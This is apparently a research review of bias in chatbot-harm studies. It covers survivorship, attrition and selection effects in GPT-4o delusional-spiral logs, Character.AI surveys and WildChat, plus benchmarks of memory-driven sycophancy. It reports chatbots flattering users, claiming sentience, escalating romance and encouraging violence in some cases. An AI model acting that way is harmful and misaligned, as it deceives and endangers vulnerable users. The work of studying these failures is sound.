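People who use voice mode are a self-selected group. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice chats as in text chats. But when the researchers assigned people to voice or text in the trial, they found no clear evidence that voice produced more emotional cues. They concluded that people who want emotional engagement tend to choose voice. If a company promoted its voice mode, its voice chats might become less emotional on average as people who weren't looking for that engagement tried it.

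### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies the logs of 19 people who were included because they or their families said they had suffered psychological harm. Some came through journalists and others through the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

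A language model labelled every message. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages, and it found that the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its own. Sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbot's messages according to one passage of the paper and more than 80% according to another. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages and violent thoughts in 82, after the researchers had checked each one by hand. The chatbot encouraged violence in a third of the violent cases and discouraged it in a sixth. (The paper also gives 17% for encouragement in one place, apparently by confusing the two figures.)

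Some of the labels are unreliable. The model labelled 37.5% of the chatbot's messages as attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. But in a validation sample, most human raters agreed with this label for only 4 of the 13 messages that had it. The totals also depend heavily on a few people. One person's log contains 31% of all the messages, and the two largest logs together contain 48%.

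The logs are most useful for studying escalation. Eleven have dates and cover between 346 and 1,006 days, far longer than the OpenAI study. Moore and colleagues found that in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at a similar point.

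Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from 19 people in *The Dynamics of Delusion* to estimate how user and chatbot influence each other. Their model predicts whether the next message will be delusional from both sides' earlier messages, with a separate baseline for each person. It fitted far better when it allowed the chatbot's delusional messages to influence the user's. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was initially weaker and lasted somewhat longer. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages took about 2.5 turns to halve and added up to the largest influence overall.

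These estimates describe the order in which things tend to happen, and Mehta and colleagues cautioned that this order doesn't prove cause. For example, a sleepless night could make a user's messages more delusional for hours and prompt similar replies from the chatbot. The feedback may also be unusually strong in these 19 people, since people with weaker feedback were less likely to come to harm and share their logs.

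Survivorship bias can arise even within a single person's log, because only long conversations have late messages. Suppose a log contains 20 conversations of 500 messages, in which the chatbot claims to be sentient in 40% of its messages, and 80 conversations of 14 messages, in which it does so in 10%. The overall rate is 16% up to the fourteenth message and 40% afterwards. The chatbot seems to become more extreme as conversations go on, although the rate stays the same within each kind of conversation. Comparing early and late messages from the same conversations avoids this error.

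Users also influence which replies researchers analyze. When someone asks ChatGPT to regenerate an answer, the exported file stores the alternatives as separate branches. Moore and colleagues had to follow one branch, and they normally chose the one that was current at the time of export. If a user regenerated sober answers until a flattering one appeared, the analysis would include only the flattering one.

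### What these logs leave out

Nobody can calculate from these 19 logs how common such spirals are, because Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases, but that count doesn't give a rate either, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. People who still believe what the chatbot told them may not think they have been harmed, so they are less likely to volunteer.

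The logs also can't reveal whether similar users left unharmed. Someone may have spent an evening hearing that his theory would transform physics, laughed and closed the window. To learn which chatbot behaviours distinguish harmful conversations from such harmless ones, researchers could use a case-control study, which compares people who were harmed with people who weren't:

*odds ratio = (harmed users who saw the behaviour ÷ harmed users who didn't) ÷ (unharmed users who saw it ÷ unharmed users who didn't)*

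In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed feelings or sentience. The odds ratio would be 2 if it had also done so with 900 of 1,000 unharmed users, but 162 if it had done so with only 100 of them. The 19 logs are consistent with both ratios, and either would be very imprecise because only one harmed user didn't see the behaviour. The unharmed group would have to include people who had used the chatbot as heavily and for as long, because heavy users have more chances to see any behaviour. It would also have to include people who had since stopped using it.

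### Character.AI users who donated their chats

Donated logs can cover a wider range of people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Of these, 237 (21%) also shared their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages in 4,664 sessions.

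The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* compares donors with non-donors using a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of donating change with each trait while the others stay the same. The table converts the regression's main coefficients into percentages. A "point" is one unit on a trait's scale, and the scales differ.

| Difference between two otherwise similar users | Odds of donating |
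|---|---|
| Single rather than in a relationship | 49% higher |
| One point more willing to disclose personal matters | 46% higher |
| One point longer tenure | 28% higher |
| One point higher well-being | 17% lower |
| One point more intensive use | 43% lower |

The supplement is inconsistent about intensity, a score that combines time spent with how much the chatbot matters in someone's daily life. According to the text, donors used Character.AI more intensively, but the regression coefficient is negative (−0.57, 95% CI −0.75 to −0.38), and the caption matches the coefficient. The text is probably wrong, because it cites this same regression, though donors might have had higher intensity on average before the adjustment for other traits. If intensive users donated less often, the logs under-represent the people who might be most attached to their chatbots.

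To correct for who donated, Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman selection model. A selection model has one equation for the outcome and another for whether the researchers observe it, and it allows the unexplained parts of the two to be correlated. The average outcome among donors is then

*E(y | donated) = xβ + ρσλ*

Here *xβ* is the average predicted from a person's measured traits, such as age, and *σ* is the spread of the unexplained part of the outcome. *ρ* is the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two equations, and *λ* is larger for donors whose traits made donation unlikely. If *ρ* is zero, no correction is needed. If it is positive, people who donated for unmeasured reasons tend to have higher outcomes, and the model removes that excess.

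The donation equation includes tenure, gender, age and relationship status. It leaves out intensity, self-disclosure and well-being, even though the first comparison linked all three to donation. The correlation *ρ* can partly make up for this, since it is meant to capture influences missing from the equations. But the correction is much more reliable when some trait affects whether people donate but not what is in their chats. In the analysis of companionship chats, gender, age and relationship status appear in both equations, so only tenure could be such a trait. Its link with donation is weak (p = 0.09), and long-standing users may well talk about different things. Without such a trait, the correction depends on the assumed shape of the unexplained variation, which the researchers can't check for non-donors.

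A simpler approach is to calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values that the missing data allow. Among donors, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. The share for the whole survey would be 19% if none of the non-donors had one and 99% if all of them did. This range is too wide to be of much use, but it shows how much any narrower estimate depends on assumptions about the 79% who didn't donate.

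Donors could also remove sensitive passages before they uploaded their chats. These passages may be missing not at random, since people are most likely to delete their most embarrassing exchanges. A researcher measuring flattery could at least have the software record how many messages each donor removed.

Survivorship bias may also explain another of the survey's findings, that people with longer tenure used Character.AI more intensively. Zhang and colleagues suggested that use might deepen engagement, which then leads to more use, but light users may also have left sooner, as they did on Reddit. A donated history with dates could help separate these explanations for one person, because it records how much they used the service months earlier. It can't do so for people who had left before the survey.

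### WildChat's unusual users

Researchers often use WildChat to study ordinary chatbot use, although its contributors chatted through Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers. Hicke and Tomlinson compared what they asked for with the requests of Copilot users, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

*JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)*

*P* and *Q* are the shares of conversations in each category for the two groups, and *M* is their average. *KL(P ‖ M)*, the sum of *P* × log(*P* ÷ *M*) over all categories, measures how far *P* is from that average. The divergence is zero when the two groups have identical shares and grows as the shares differ more.

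| WildChat users compared with | Purpose of conversations | Subject of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot users active on 1–10 days | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Copilot users active on 26 days or more | 0.26 | 0.19 |

WildChat users resemble Copilot's most active users more than its occasional ones, but they differ from both. Creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations even among WildChat's least active users, compared with 3.5% for Copilot's least active users and 6.4% for its most active. A chatbot can easily flatter users when giving feedback on their stories, so the flattery rate in WildChat may be a poor guide to the rate among people who mostly look up facts.

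Some of the "users" are computer programs. Prompts built from repeated templates make up 39% of the full WildChat collection. The most common template, which appears 200,698 times, is an instruction to play a character in a gaming chat group and be playful. A burst of such prompts from a developer can change the tone of the log even if people's chats stay the same. Hicke and Tomlinson ended their main analysis at September 2024 because these prompts surged afterwards.

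### When an internet address stands for a person

Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses that people seemed to share and those with more than 161 conversations. This left 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 hashed addresses, an average of 1.4 each, so at least 62% of the addresses appeared only once. Some belonged to people who tried the chatbot and gave up, but others may have belonged to people who came back from a different address.

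A user whose address changes looks like one who has left, as can a user who deletes cookies in the Copilot data. Suppose 80% of users return each month, but only 70% of those keep the same address. The monthly return rate in the log is then 56%. After six months, 26% of the original users are still active, but only 3% under their original address. Some of the users who appear to stay are therefore people with stable internet connections, such as office workers, rather than people who especially like the chatbot.

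A shared or reassigned IP address can make two people look like one returning user. For example, one student tries the chatbot on a university network in January and never uses it again, and another starts in June from the same address. The change in who is using the chatbot then looks like a change in one person's habits, and user fixed effects can't remove it because they treat the two students as one person.

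In general, if a share *q* of the addresses seen in both periods belong to different people each time,

*measured within-user change = (1 − q) × real within-user change + q × average difference between the two people*

For example, suppose no user's flattery rate changes, but a quarter of the returning addresses have passed from one person to another. If the rate averaged 19% for the earlier people and 35% for the later ones, the average within-user rate in the log would appear to rise by 4 points.

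Filtering out addresses linked to many countries or languages still leaves some that several people share, because two students at the same university may have the same country and language. Researchers could check whether the measured change grows with the time between an address's appearances, since a longer gap gives the address more time to pass to someone else. But real change may also grow with time, so this pattern would suggest that different people had used the address without proving it. In a new collection, storing a random code in each user's browser would distinguish most people on the same network, but researchers would still lose track of anyone who cleared their browser data or changed devices.

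## Character.AI: people who left the survey and people who left the product

When an IP address disappears from WildChat, researchers can't tell whether the user stopped using the chatbot or just moved. Survey researchers can ask, but only the people they can still reach. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice. By the second survey, some had stopped responding to the researchers and some had stopped using the chatbot.

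The first survey ran from September 2024 to September 2025 and had 1,182 participants, all from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The second survey followed about a year later on average, and 439 of the original participants answered it. Of those, 331 were still using Character.AI and 108 had stopped.

By the first survey, these people had already used Character.AI for longer than many users do. To qualify, they had to have used it for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters, and half had used it for over a year. In the group's earlier survey, eligibility rules excluded all but 1,417 of the 2,836 people who enrolled, according to *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025). A quarter of those who answered the second survey had quit, but that figure describes established users, and new sign-ups probably quit faster.

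### Leaving Prolific and leaving Character.AI

Of the original sample, 743 people (63%) did not take the second survey. That is a heavy loss for one year. A panel of American voters mentioned in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (Deng, Hillygus and colleagues, 2013) lost 36% in slightly less time.

But few of the 743 seem to have refused. Nearly 60% of the first sample, about 700 people, were no longer active on Prolific, so the researchers couldn't contact them. Of the about 480 still active, more than 90% answered. Most study attrition therefore came from people leaving Prolific, which is unrelated to chatbots.

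The people who dropped out were not a random selection, so their absence could bias the results. Zhang and colleagues used a logistic regression to predict who would answer the second survey. Intensity of use, measured as in the group's study of donated chats, had a coefficient of −0.46 (95% CI −0.64 to −0.28). Someone whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average therefore had 37% lower odds of answering than an otherwise similar person at the average. Single people and people with lower well-being were more likely to answer.

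Intensity had the opposite association with leaving the product. Among the 439 people who answered, each additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with 1.95 times the odds of still using the chatbot (95% CI 1.45 to 2.64). Neither companionship use nor willingness to disclose personal matters predicted continued use after adjusting for intensity.

A hypothetical group of 1,000 people illustrates the effect of these two associations. The 500 heavier users each have a 32% chance of answering a second survey and an 82% chance of still using the chatbot. For the 500 lighter users, the chances are 43% and 70%. These chances roughly match the published odds ratios, and the calculation assumes that answering and continuing are unrelated within each group.

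| Group | Heavier users | Lighter users | Share of heavier users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the start | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Answered the second survey | 160 | 215 | 43% |
| Still using the chatbot | 410 | 350 | 54% |
| Answered and still using it | 131 | 151 | 47% |

Heavier users become less common among survey respondents and more common in the chat log. If they also get more flattery, these shifts alone would lower average flattery in the survey and raise it in the log. A researcher therefore can't assume that a bias found in surveys of chatbot users has the same direction in logs.

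The odds ratio of 1.95 is uncertain because it comes only from people who answered the survey, apparently without any correction for who responded. If heavy users who gave up Character.AI also tended to leave Prolific, the survey would miss many of the heavy users who quit, and the ratio would be too high. Character.AI could settle this with its own logs, which cover people whether or not they are on Prolific. If the missing participants quit at the same rate as the others, about 560 of the 743 were still chatting.

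### Counting quitters as zero

Zhang and colleagues gave the 108 people who had quit a score of zero for intensity, companionship use and self-disclosure at the second survey. They could do this because those people had told them that they had stopped. For an amount of use, zero is a reasonable value. (The paper describes the 108 both as having stopped using Character.AI and as no longer using chatbots. Zero would be wrong for anyone who had moved to ChatGPT for company if the researchers wanted to measure chatbot use in general.)

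In a chat log, an account with no messages may belong to someone who has left, taken a break or opened another account. Even if the researcher knows that the person has left, they have no flattery rate to record. Entering 0% would wrongly imply that the model had stopped flattering them. In the example of the thousand chatbot users, doing this would make the flattery rate fall from 19% to 7% in six months, although no user's rate had changed.

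Unlike a log, the survey also includes information about people after they left the product. The 108 former users reported their well-being and how much time they spent with other people, as continuing users did.

Counting quitters as zero, however, mixes whether people still use the chatbot with how they use it. The self-disclosure scale runs from 1 to 7, and continuing users averaged about 4.9. With a quarter of the sample at zero, about two-thirds of the variation in the scores comes from the gap between quitters and everyone else. With quitters included, one standard deviation more self-disclosure at the first survey predicted only 0.14 standard deviations more at the second, compared with 0.37 among continuing users alone. Intensity at the first survey predicted later self-disclosure less strongly when quitters were excluded (0.19 rather than 0.28), probably because it partly predicted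 who would stay.

The change in companionship use depends even more on this choice. Zhang and colleagues asked people to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords, and a language model classified the answers. Among the 331 continuing users, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%). Both figures cover the same people, so the number rose because individual users' answers changed. Some of the rise may reflect fuller answers, since the number who described several types of use also grew, from 153 to 180.

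If quitters count as having no companionship use, 217 of all 439 respondents (49%) had it at the second survey. Companionship use at the first survey did not predict quitting, so the initial share among all 439 was probably also about 52%. Companionship use therefore rose by 14 points among those who stayed but fell by about 3 points among all respondents. A developer needs the first figure to understand what current users do with the product, while a researcher studying what became of the people who started needs the second.

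Neither figure shows why the continuing users changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that Character.AI may have altered its models or moderation during the study. They also changed a question between surveys, first asking people to choose a single main reason for using chatbots and later asking them to rate each reason separately, so those answers can't show a trend.

### An apparent fall in well-being

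Participants also rated six statements about their well-being from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.79 in the first survey and 4.40 in the second. Someone who saw only these averages might conclude that a year of using AI companions had made people less happy.

But the first average covers all 1,182 participants and the second only the 439 who returned, and less happy people were more likely to return. The covariance formula used earlier for flattery gives an approximate size for this composition change:

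*first mean of returners − first mean of everyone ≈ logistic coefficient × (1 − share who returned) × standard deviation*

The coefficient for well-being as a predictor of returning was −0.32 per standard deviation, 37% of people returned, and the published figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The returners would therefore have started about 0.27 points below the full sample, which would account for roughly two-thirds of the 0.39-point fall. This estimate ignores the links between well-being and the other traits that predicted returning. Single people, for example, made up 41% of the first sample and 52% of the second. If they were less happy on average, the change in who answered would account for more of the fall. The first-survey average for the 439 returners would give an exact figure.

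The averages for chatbot use have a similar problem. The mean score for daily time on Character.AI fell from 2.69 to 2.24 on a six-step scale, but the second survey's averages seem to leave out people who had quit the product. Answers to the statement that chatting is part of everyday activity had a standard deviation of 1.88, which would have been at least 2.3 if a quarter of the answers had been zeros. The first mean therefore covers 1,182 people and the second seems to cover only about 331, after many heavy users had left the survey and many light users had left Character.AI.

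The study's main conclusions come from models that adjust for each person's initial well-being, not from these averages. In those models, people who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey had slightly lower well-being at that time. One standard deviation more intensity went with 0.08 standard deviations less well-being among all 439 respondents, and with 0.12 less among the 331 continuing users. A survey of current users would have produced something like the larger figure, although the two aren't strictly comparable because the standard deviation of intensity differs between the samples. The researchers measured use and well-being at the same time, so the link may also reflect unhappy people turning to chatbots more.

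### Heckman's correction, step by step

Zhang and colleagues used the Heckman selection model to correct for study attrition. Their group had earlier applied the model to people who donated chat logs.

It begins with an equation for who answers again. Each participant has a score *zγ*, calculated from traits measured in the first survey, and an unmeasured part *u*. The model assumes that a person answers if *zγ + u* exceeds zero. If *u* follows a standard normal distribution, this is a probit model, and the probability of answering is *Φ(zγ)*, the area under the normal curve to the left of *zγ*. The researchers could fit it to all 1,182 people because everyone had answered the first survey.

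The next step is to work out what the fact that someone answered reveals about *u*. A person with a 90% predicted chance of answering needed no unusual reason to do so. A person with a 10% chance must have had a large *u*, perhaps because they had just lost their job and needed the money. The average *u* among people who answered with a given score is the inverse Mills ratio,

*λ = φ(zγ) ÷ Φ(zγ)*

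where *φ(zγ)* is the height of the normal curve at that score.

The last step adds *ρσλ*, the correction term from the earlier formula, to the equation for later chatbot use. This term is the average of *e* among respondents, where *e* is the part of later use that measured traits don't predict. The table shows the term's size when *ρ*, the correlation between *e* and *u*, is 0.3.

| Predicted chance of answering | Inverse Mills ratio | Average *e* among those who answered, in standard deviations |
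|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 37% | 1.02 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.53 |

For the models of chatbot use, Zhang and colleagues estimated the equations for survey response and chatbot use together. The correlations between the equations' error terms were 0.29 for intensity, 0.31 for self-disclosure and 0.37 for companionship use. The positive correlations mean that people who answered for unmeasured reasons tended to use chatbots more at the second survey than their traits predicted. For example, someone who starts a full-time job may leave Prolific and have less time for Character.AI. At the average response rate, a correlation of 0.3 puts respondents' unexplained chatbot use about 0.3 standard deviations above that of the full sample.

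This doesn't contradict the finding that intensive users were less likely to answer. That finding is about how much people used chatbots at the start, while *ρ* is about later use that their starting point doesn't explain.

The published tables give no margins of error for the correlations. The correlation for companionship was 0.37 when the researchers measured companionship with people's ratings and 0.08 when they used the keyword descriptions. Attrition may well have affected the results, but the size of the effect is hard to determine.

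For the well-being models, Zhang and colleagues used a two-step version, calculating *λ* from the probit model and then adding it to the later regressions as a variable. In the main model of intensity and well-being, the coefficient on *λ* was 0.01 (95% CI −0.07 to 0.09), so they found no sign that people's unmeasured reasons for answering were related to their later well-being.

### Do prior approvals affect only who answers?

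As with the donated chats, the correction works best if some variable affects who is observed but has no other connection with the outcome. Two people might be alike except in this variable, which gives one an 80% chance of answering and the other a 30% chance. Their inverse Mills ratios are 0.35 and 1.16. If *ρ* is 0.3, respondents like the second should score about 0.24 standard deviations higher on the outcome than respondents like the first. The model can use that gap to estimate *ρ*.

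Without such a variable, the model calculates *λ* from the same traits that appear in the outcome equation. Over the middle range of probabilities, *λ* is almost a linear function of *zγ*, so only a slight curve distinguishes it from the direct effects of those traits.

In the models of chatbot use, three variables appear only in the equation for who answers: initial well-being, how human people found the chatbots, and how many of each person's earlier tasks researchers on Prolific had approved. Well-being could easily affect later chatbot use, and how human the chatbots seemed hardly predicted who would answer (a coefficient of −0.04). Prior approvals are the best candidate for a variable that predicts answering without affecting chatbot use. One standard deviation more approvals doubled the odds of answering, which makes sense because people who have done many paid surveys are likely to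 be doing them a year later.

It is much less certain that approvals have no other connection with the outcomes. Someone with thousands of approvals may spend most of the day at a computer, perhaps because they work from home or have no other job. This could affect how much they use chatbots, how often they see other people and how happy they are. If people with more approvals use chatbots less for reasons like these, the gap of 0.24 standard deviations could appear even if *ρ* were zero.

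The study's results for time spent with other people may reflect this problem. In those models, *λ* had a coefficient between 0.15 and 0.18. If approvals affect only whether people answer, the positive coefficient means that people with unmeasured reasons to answer also spent more time with others. But the regression can't separate this explanation from the possibility that people with few approvals, who have a large *λ*, simply spend less time online.

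The first survey allows a partial check, because attrition between the surveys can't have affected it. If approvals predicted chatbot use or well-being in that survey after adjusting for the other traits, they would be a poor choice. Passing the check would make them more credible but wouldn't prove that they are unrelated to later outcomes.

Randomisation would provide a better variable. Everyone who completed the second survey received $10. If the researchers had offered $20 to a random half of the participants, the size of the offer would have affected their chance of answering but been unrelated to their habits. A chatbot developer could similarly send reminder emails to a random selection of users and use the emails to study who remains in the log. But the emails may also change what people do when they return, and therefore the content of the log. Someone who opens the chatbot only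 because of a reminder might ask for a joke and leave.

### Giving more weight to users who were likely to leave

Inverse probability weighting is simpler than Heckman's model and doesn't need a special variable. It weights each person still present by one divided by the probability that someone like them would remain. However, it assumes the data are missing at random.

In the thousand-user example, users with frequent flattery had a 90% chance of returning each month, and so a 53% chance of still being present after six months. Each of the 159 who remain therefore gets a weight of 1.9. The others had a 60% chance of returning each month and a 4.7% chance of lasting six months, so each of the 33 who remain gets a weight of 21.4. The weighted sample again represents 300 people with frequent flattery and 700 with little, and the flattery rate falls from 35% back to 19%.

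The correction relies heavily on those 33 people. If one of them got flattery in every chat that month, the weighted rate would rise by nearly 2 percentage points. The 192 remaining users provide about as much precision as 64 equally weighted users would. By the twelfth month, one or two rarely flattered users are left, and each would need a weight of 459. If none were left, no weight could represent them. Deng and colleagues also warn that very large weights can make estimates unstable.

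The weighting also works only if the log records each user's group. Otherwise, every user appears to have had the same 19% chance of remaining, everyone gets a weight of 5.2, and the rate stays at 35%.

If an analyst guesses each user's group from their first few chats and puts 80% of each group in the right category, the weighted rate is 31%, so the correction removes only about a quarter of the 16-point error. Users wrongly labeled as rarely flattered are much more likely to stay than those correctly labeled. After six months they make up more than half of that category, and the analyst gives them the large weight meant for users who really are rarely flattered.

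Longer chat histories would make the classification more accurate, and an analyst can update the return probabilities each month as chats arrive, but the users who leave first have the shortest histories. In the Character.AI survey, weighting could have corrected for the lower response among intensive and happier users, because Zhang and colleagues had measured both traits, but not for unmeasured changes such as a new job between the surveys.

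### Testing for attrition bias

A simple test, suggested earlier for Claude, compares the first data from people who later left with the first data from people who stayed. In the thousand-user example, flattery appeared in 35% of the first-month chats of users who lasted six months and in 15% of those of users who didn't. Any researcher with a log that links each user's chats can make this comparison. Zhang and colleagues did the survey version with a regression of who answered, and Deng and colleagues cite earlier studies of who drops out of panels, including 1998 work by Fitzgerald, Gottschalk and Moffitt.

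A clear difference shows that data are not missing completely at random, but this can also be true when the test finds no difference. In the earlier example, half of the users left just before their flattery rate would have fallen, but the test would find no difference because everyone started at 25%.

*Testing for Selectivity Bias in Panel Data Models* (Verbeek and Nijman, 1992) proposed tests that don't require a theory of why people leave. Some add a variable to the regression, such as the number of periods in which a person took part or whether they were present in the previous one. If that variable predicts the outcome, the people who take part more differ in some unmeasured way. Other tests compare the estimates from a balanced panel with those from all the available data. If selection causes no bias, the two should differ only by chance.

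A researcher needs to choose a test that matches the estimate. Among the thousand users, stayers and leavers differ greatly at the start, but the departures bias only the average flattery rate, not the within-user estimate.

These tests can also miss serious bias. Verbeek and Nijman simulated three-period panels in which selection made the balanced-panel fixed-effects estimate 78% too low. Their figures imply that, with 500 people, comparing the balanced and full panels using random effects (a related method that doesn't remove each person's constant level) would detect the problem about 77% of the time. The tests with an added variable would detect it about 5% of the time, the same rate at which they would raise false alarms if there were no bias. A log with a million users would make all the tests more sensitive, but comparing the balanced and full estimates fails at any sample size if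 selection distorts both equally.

A researcher can instead model attrition and the outcome together. *Attrition Bias in Experimental and Panel Data* (Wise and Hausman, 1979) does this for a trial of guaranteed income in Gary, Indiana. Deng and colleagues explain that in this model, the chance of leaving before the second period can depend on what the outcome would be in that period, but not on the first outcome. The model would therefore fit a user who quits because the chatbot is flattering him too much this month, but not one who quits because of what it told him last month.

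### Refreshment samples

Data from outside the panel can replace some of these assumptions. *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 1998) shows what researchers can learn from a refreshment sample taken at the time of the second survey.

Suppose 1,000 people take a first survey, and 450 say they are lonely. A year later, 400 of them answer again. Of these, 200 were lonely the first time and 220 are lonely now, a rise from 50% to 55%. The researchers also survey a refreshment sample, a new group drawn from the same population, and find that 45% are lonely. This suggests that about 450 of the original 1,000 are lonely now, including 230 of the 600 who didn't answer again. Average loneliness in the full group hasn't changed, so the rise among people who answered twice was misleading.

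This conclusion needs no model of attrition, provided that the new sample represents the original population and almost everyone in it answers. Finding out which individuals changed does require a model. Of the 600 people who dropped out, 250 were lonely at first and 230 are lonely now, but based on these data, the number in both groups could be anything from 0 to 230.

Hirano and colleagues closed this gap by assuming that the first and second answers may both affect the log-odds of dropping out, but that the effect of one doesn't depend on the other. Their model includes two special cases: missingness at random, in which the second answer has no effect, and Wise and Hausman's version, in which the first answer has no effect. The refreshment sample can then help researchers choose between them.

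Deng and colleagues tested the approach on 500 simulated panels, each with 10,000 people and a refreshment sample of 5,000. In one group, the true chance of a "yes" in the second survey was 57%. The model that assumed missingness at random estimated 63% on average, Wise and Hausman's 61%, and Hirano and colleagues' 57%. But when dropping out also depended on the combination of first and second answers, Hirano and colleagues' model gave 53%. Because that model assumes the combination has no effect of its own, Deng and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with several plausible values for that effect. *Nonignorable Attrition in Multi-period Panels with Refreshment Samples* extends the model to studies with more than two periods.

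A refreshment sample for the Character.AI study would have to consist of people who would have qualified for the first survey, including those who had since quit the product.

For a chat log, the developer would need new chats from people who had left. It could pay a random sample of the original cohort, including leavers, to use the chatbot for a week, although people might ask different things when they are paid. It could also ask leavers for permission to send their old requests to the current model and measure the flattery in its replies. That would show how the model now responds to what they used to ask, but not what they would have asked if they had stayed.

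## Memory settings: users who switch memory off

Sending former users' old requests to the current model would leave out what the chatbot had stored about each person, which shaped the original replies. Memory can cause real within-user change, but people can switch it off, and those who dislike its effects have the most reason to. A log of chats with memory on may therefore come mainly from people who like what memory does.

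### How stored facts change an answer

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual memory setup, in which the product stores short written statements about the user and places them before each new question. Someone who asks whether to quit her job might get a cautious answer without memory, and an enthusiastic one if the stored text describes her as a born entrepreneur.

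ChatGPT's memory consists of "saved memories" and insights it gathers from past chats, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. People can ask it to save something, but they rarely do. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from people who had donated their ChatGPT data and found that only 4% followed an explicit request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 4.6% of 7,051 updates. About half of the entries that Dash and colleagues studied contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. For most people, the main choice about memory is therefore whether to have it on.

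The process that extracts memories can itself encourage sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) generated conversations in which a simulated user held a mistaken belief, and fed them to three commercial memory systems. It then asked models a related question and counted how often models that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's mistaken answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it saw the whole earlier conversation and 18% to 41% of the time when it saw only the extracted memories. On science questions, it switched 1.1% of the time with the whole conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% with only the memories.

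Bensal and colleagues traced much of the increase to extraction, which tended to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. When the simulated user admitted the mistake, the rate on moral questions for the worst system, Mem0, fell from 42% to 7%. An assistant may therefore treat two users differently months after giving them the same correction, depending on whether they accepted it in the chat.

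### Two weeks of chats from 38 students

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used chats from 38 students at American colleges. For two weeks, the students took their everyday questions to the study's chatbot, which ran GPT-4.1 Mini, and sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then summarized each student's conversation in a memory profile.

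Five models responded to ten everyday conflicts adapted from the same Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had used. In each case, the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as agreement sycophancy if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample.

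The table gives each model's rate without context and the change, in percentage points, when the model had a student's full conversation or memory profile.

| Model | Rate without context | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
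| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With memory profiles, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from siding with the user in under a third of its replies to about three-quarters. (Strictly, the estimated changes are for students who were neither men nor liberals, because the regression let the effect differ for those groups. The differences were not significant, but 38 people are too few to rule them out.)

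Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.1 did not follow the pattern. Jain and colleagues suggested that Llama may have been bad at building memory profiles. Its 25-point increase with full conversations is hard to interpret because the researchers excluded 38% of the conversations, which had made it produce gibberish. Its rate also rose by 15 points when they gave it synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the student.

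Every student in this experiment got a memory profile, whether or not they would have chosen one, so the increases in sycophancy can't be explained by people who dislike memory switching it off. Students could delete exchanges from the study, but only six did, removing 14 queries in total. The researchers built the profiles with a simple prompt, and commercial memory systems may work differently. They also made only one set of profiles, at the end of the two weeks, so the experiment doesn't show whether sycophancy grows as memory accumulates.

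### PersistBench and tests of newer models

PersistBench tested 18 models on 200 items, each pairing a set of memories with a neutral question whose answer shouldn't depend on the user's beliefs. The median model failed 97.8% of the items by deferring to the memories. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 59%, and three models failed every item.

PersistBench measures whether models can resist the influence of memory in difficult cases, not how often such cases occur, so its results don't mean that memory leads to flattery in nearly every chat. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept those that also made other models fail. Each model answered each item three times and failed it if any answer was sycophantic. With a single answer per item, the median failure rate was about 87%, and the rate for GPT-5.2 was 36%.

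In its control experiments, five models that received no memories still failed about 30% of the time. That rate may be too high, since the judge could see the memories and might have counted a response as a failure for agreeing with a belief the model had never seen. In a test on 50 items, replacing each user's memories with another user's lowered failure rates from 59–100% to 6–42%. Memory thus has its greatest effect when a question relates to something stored.

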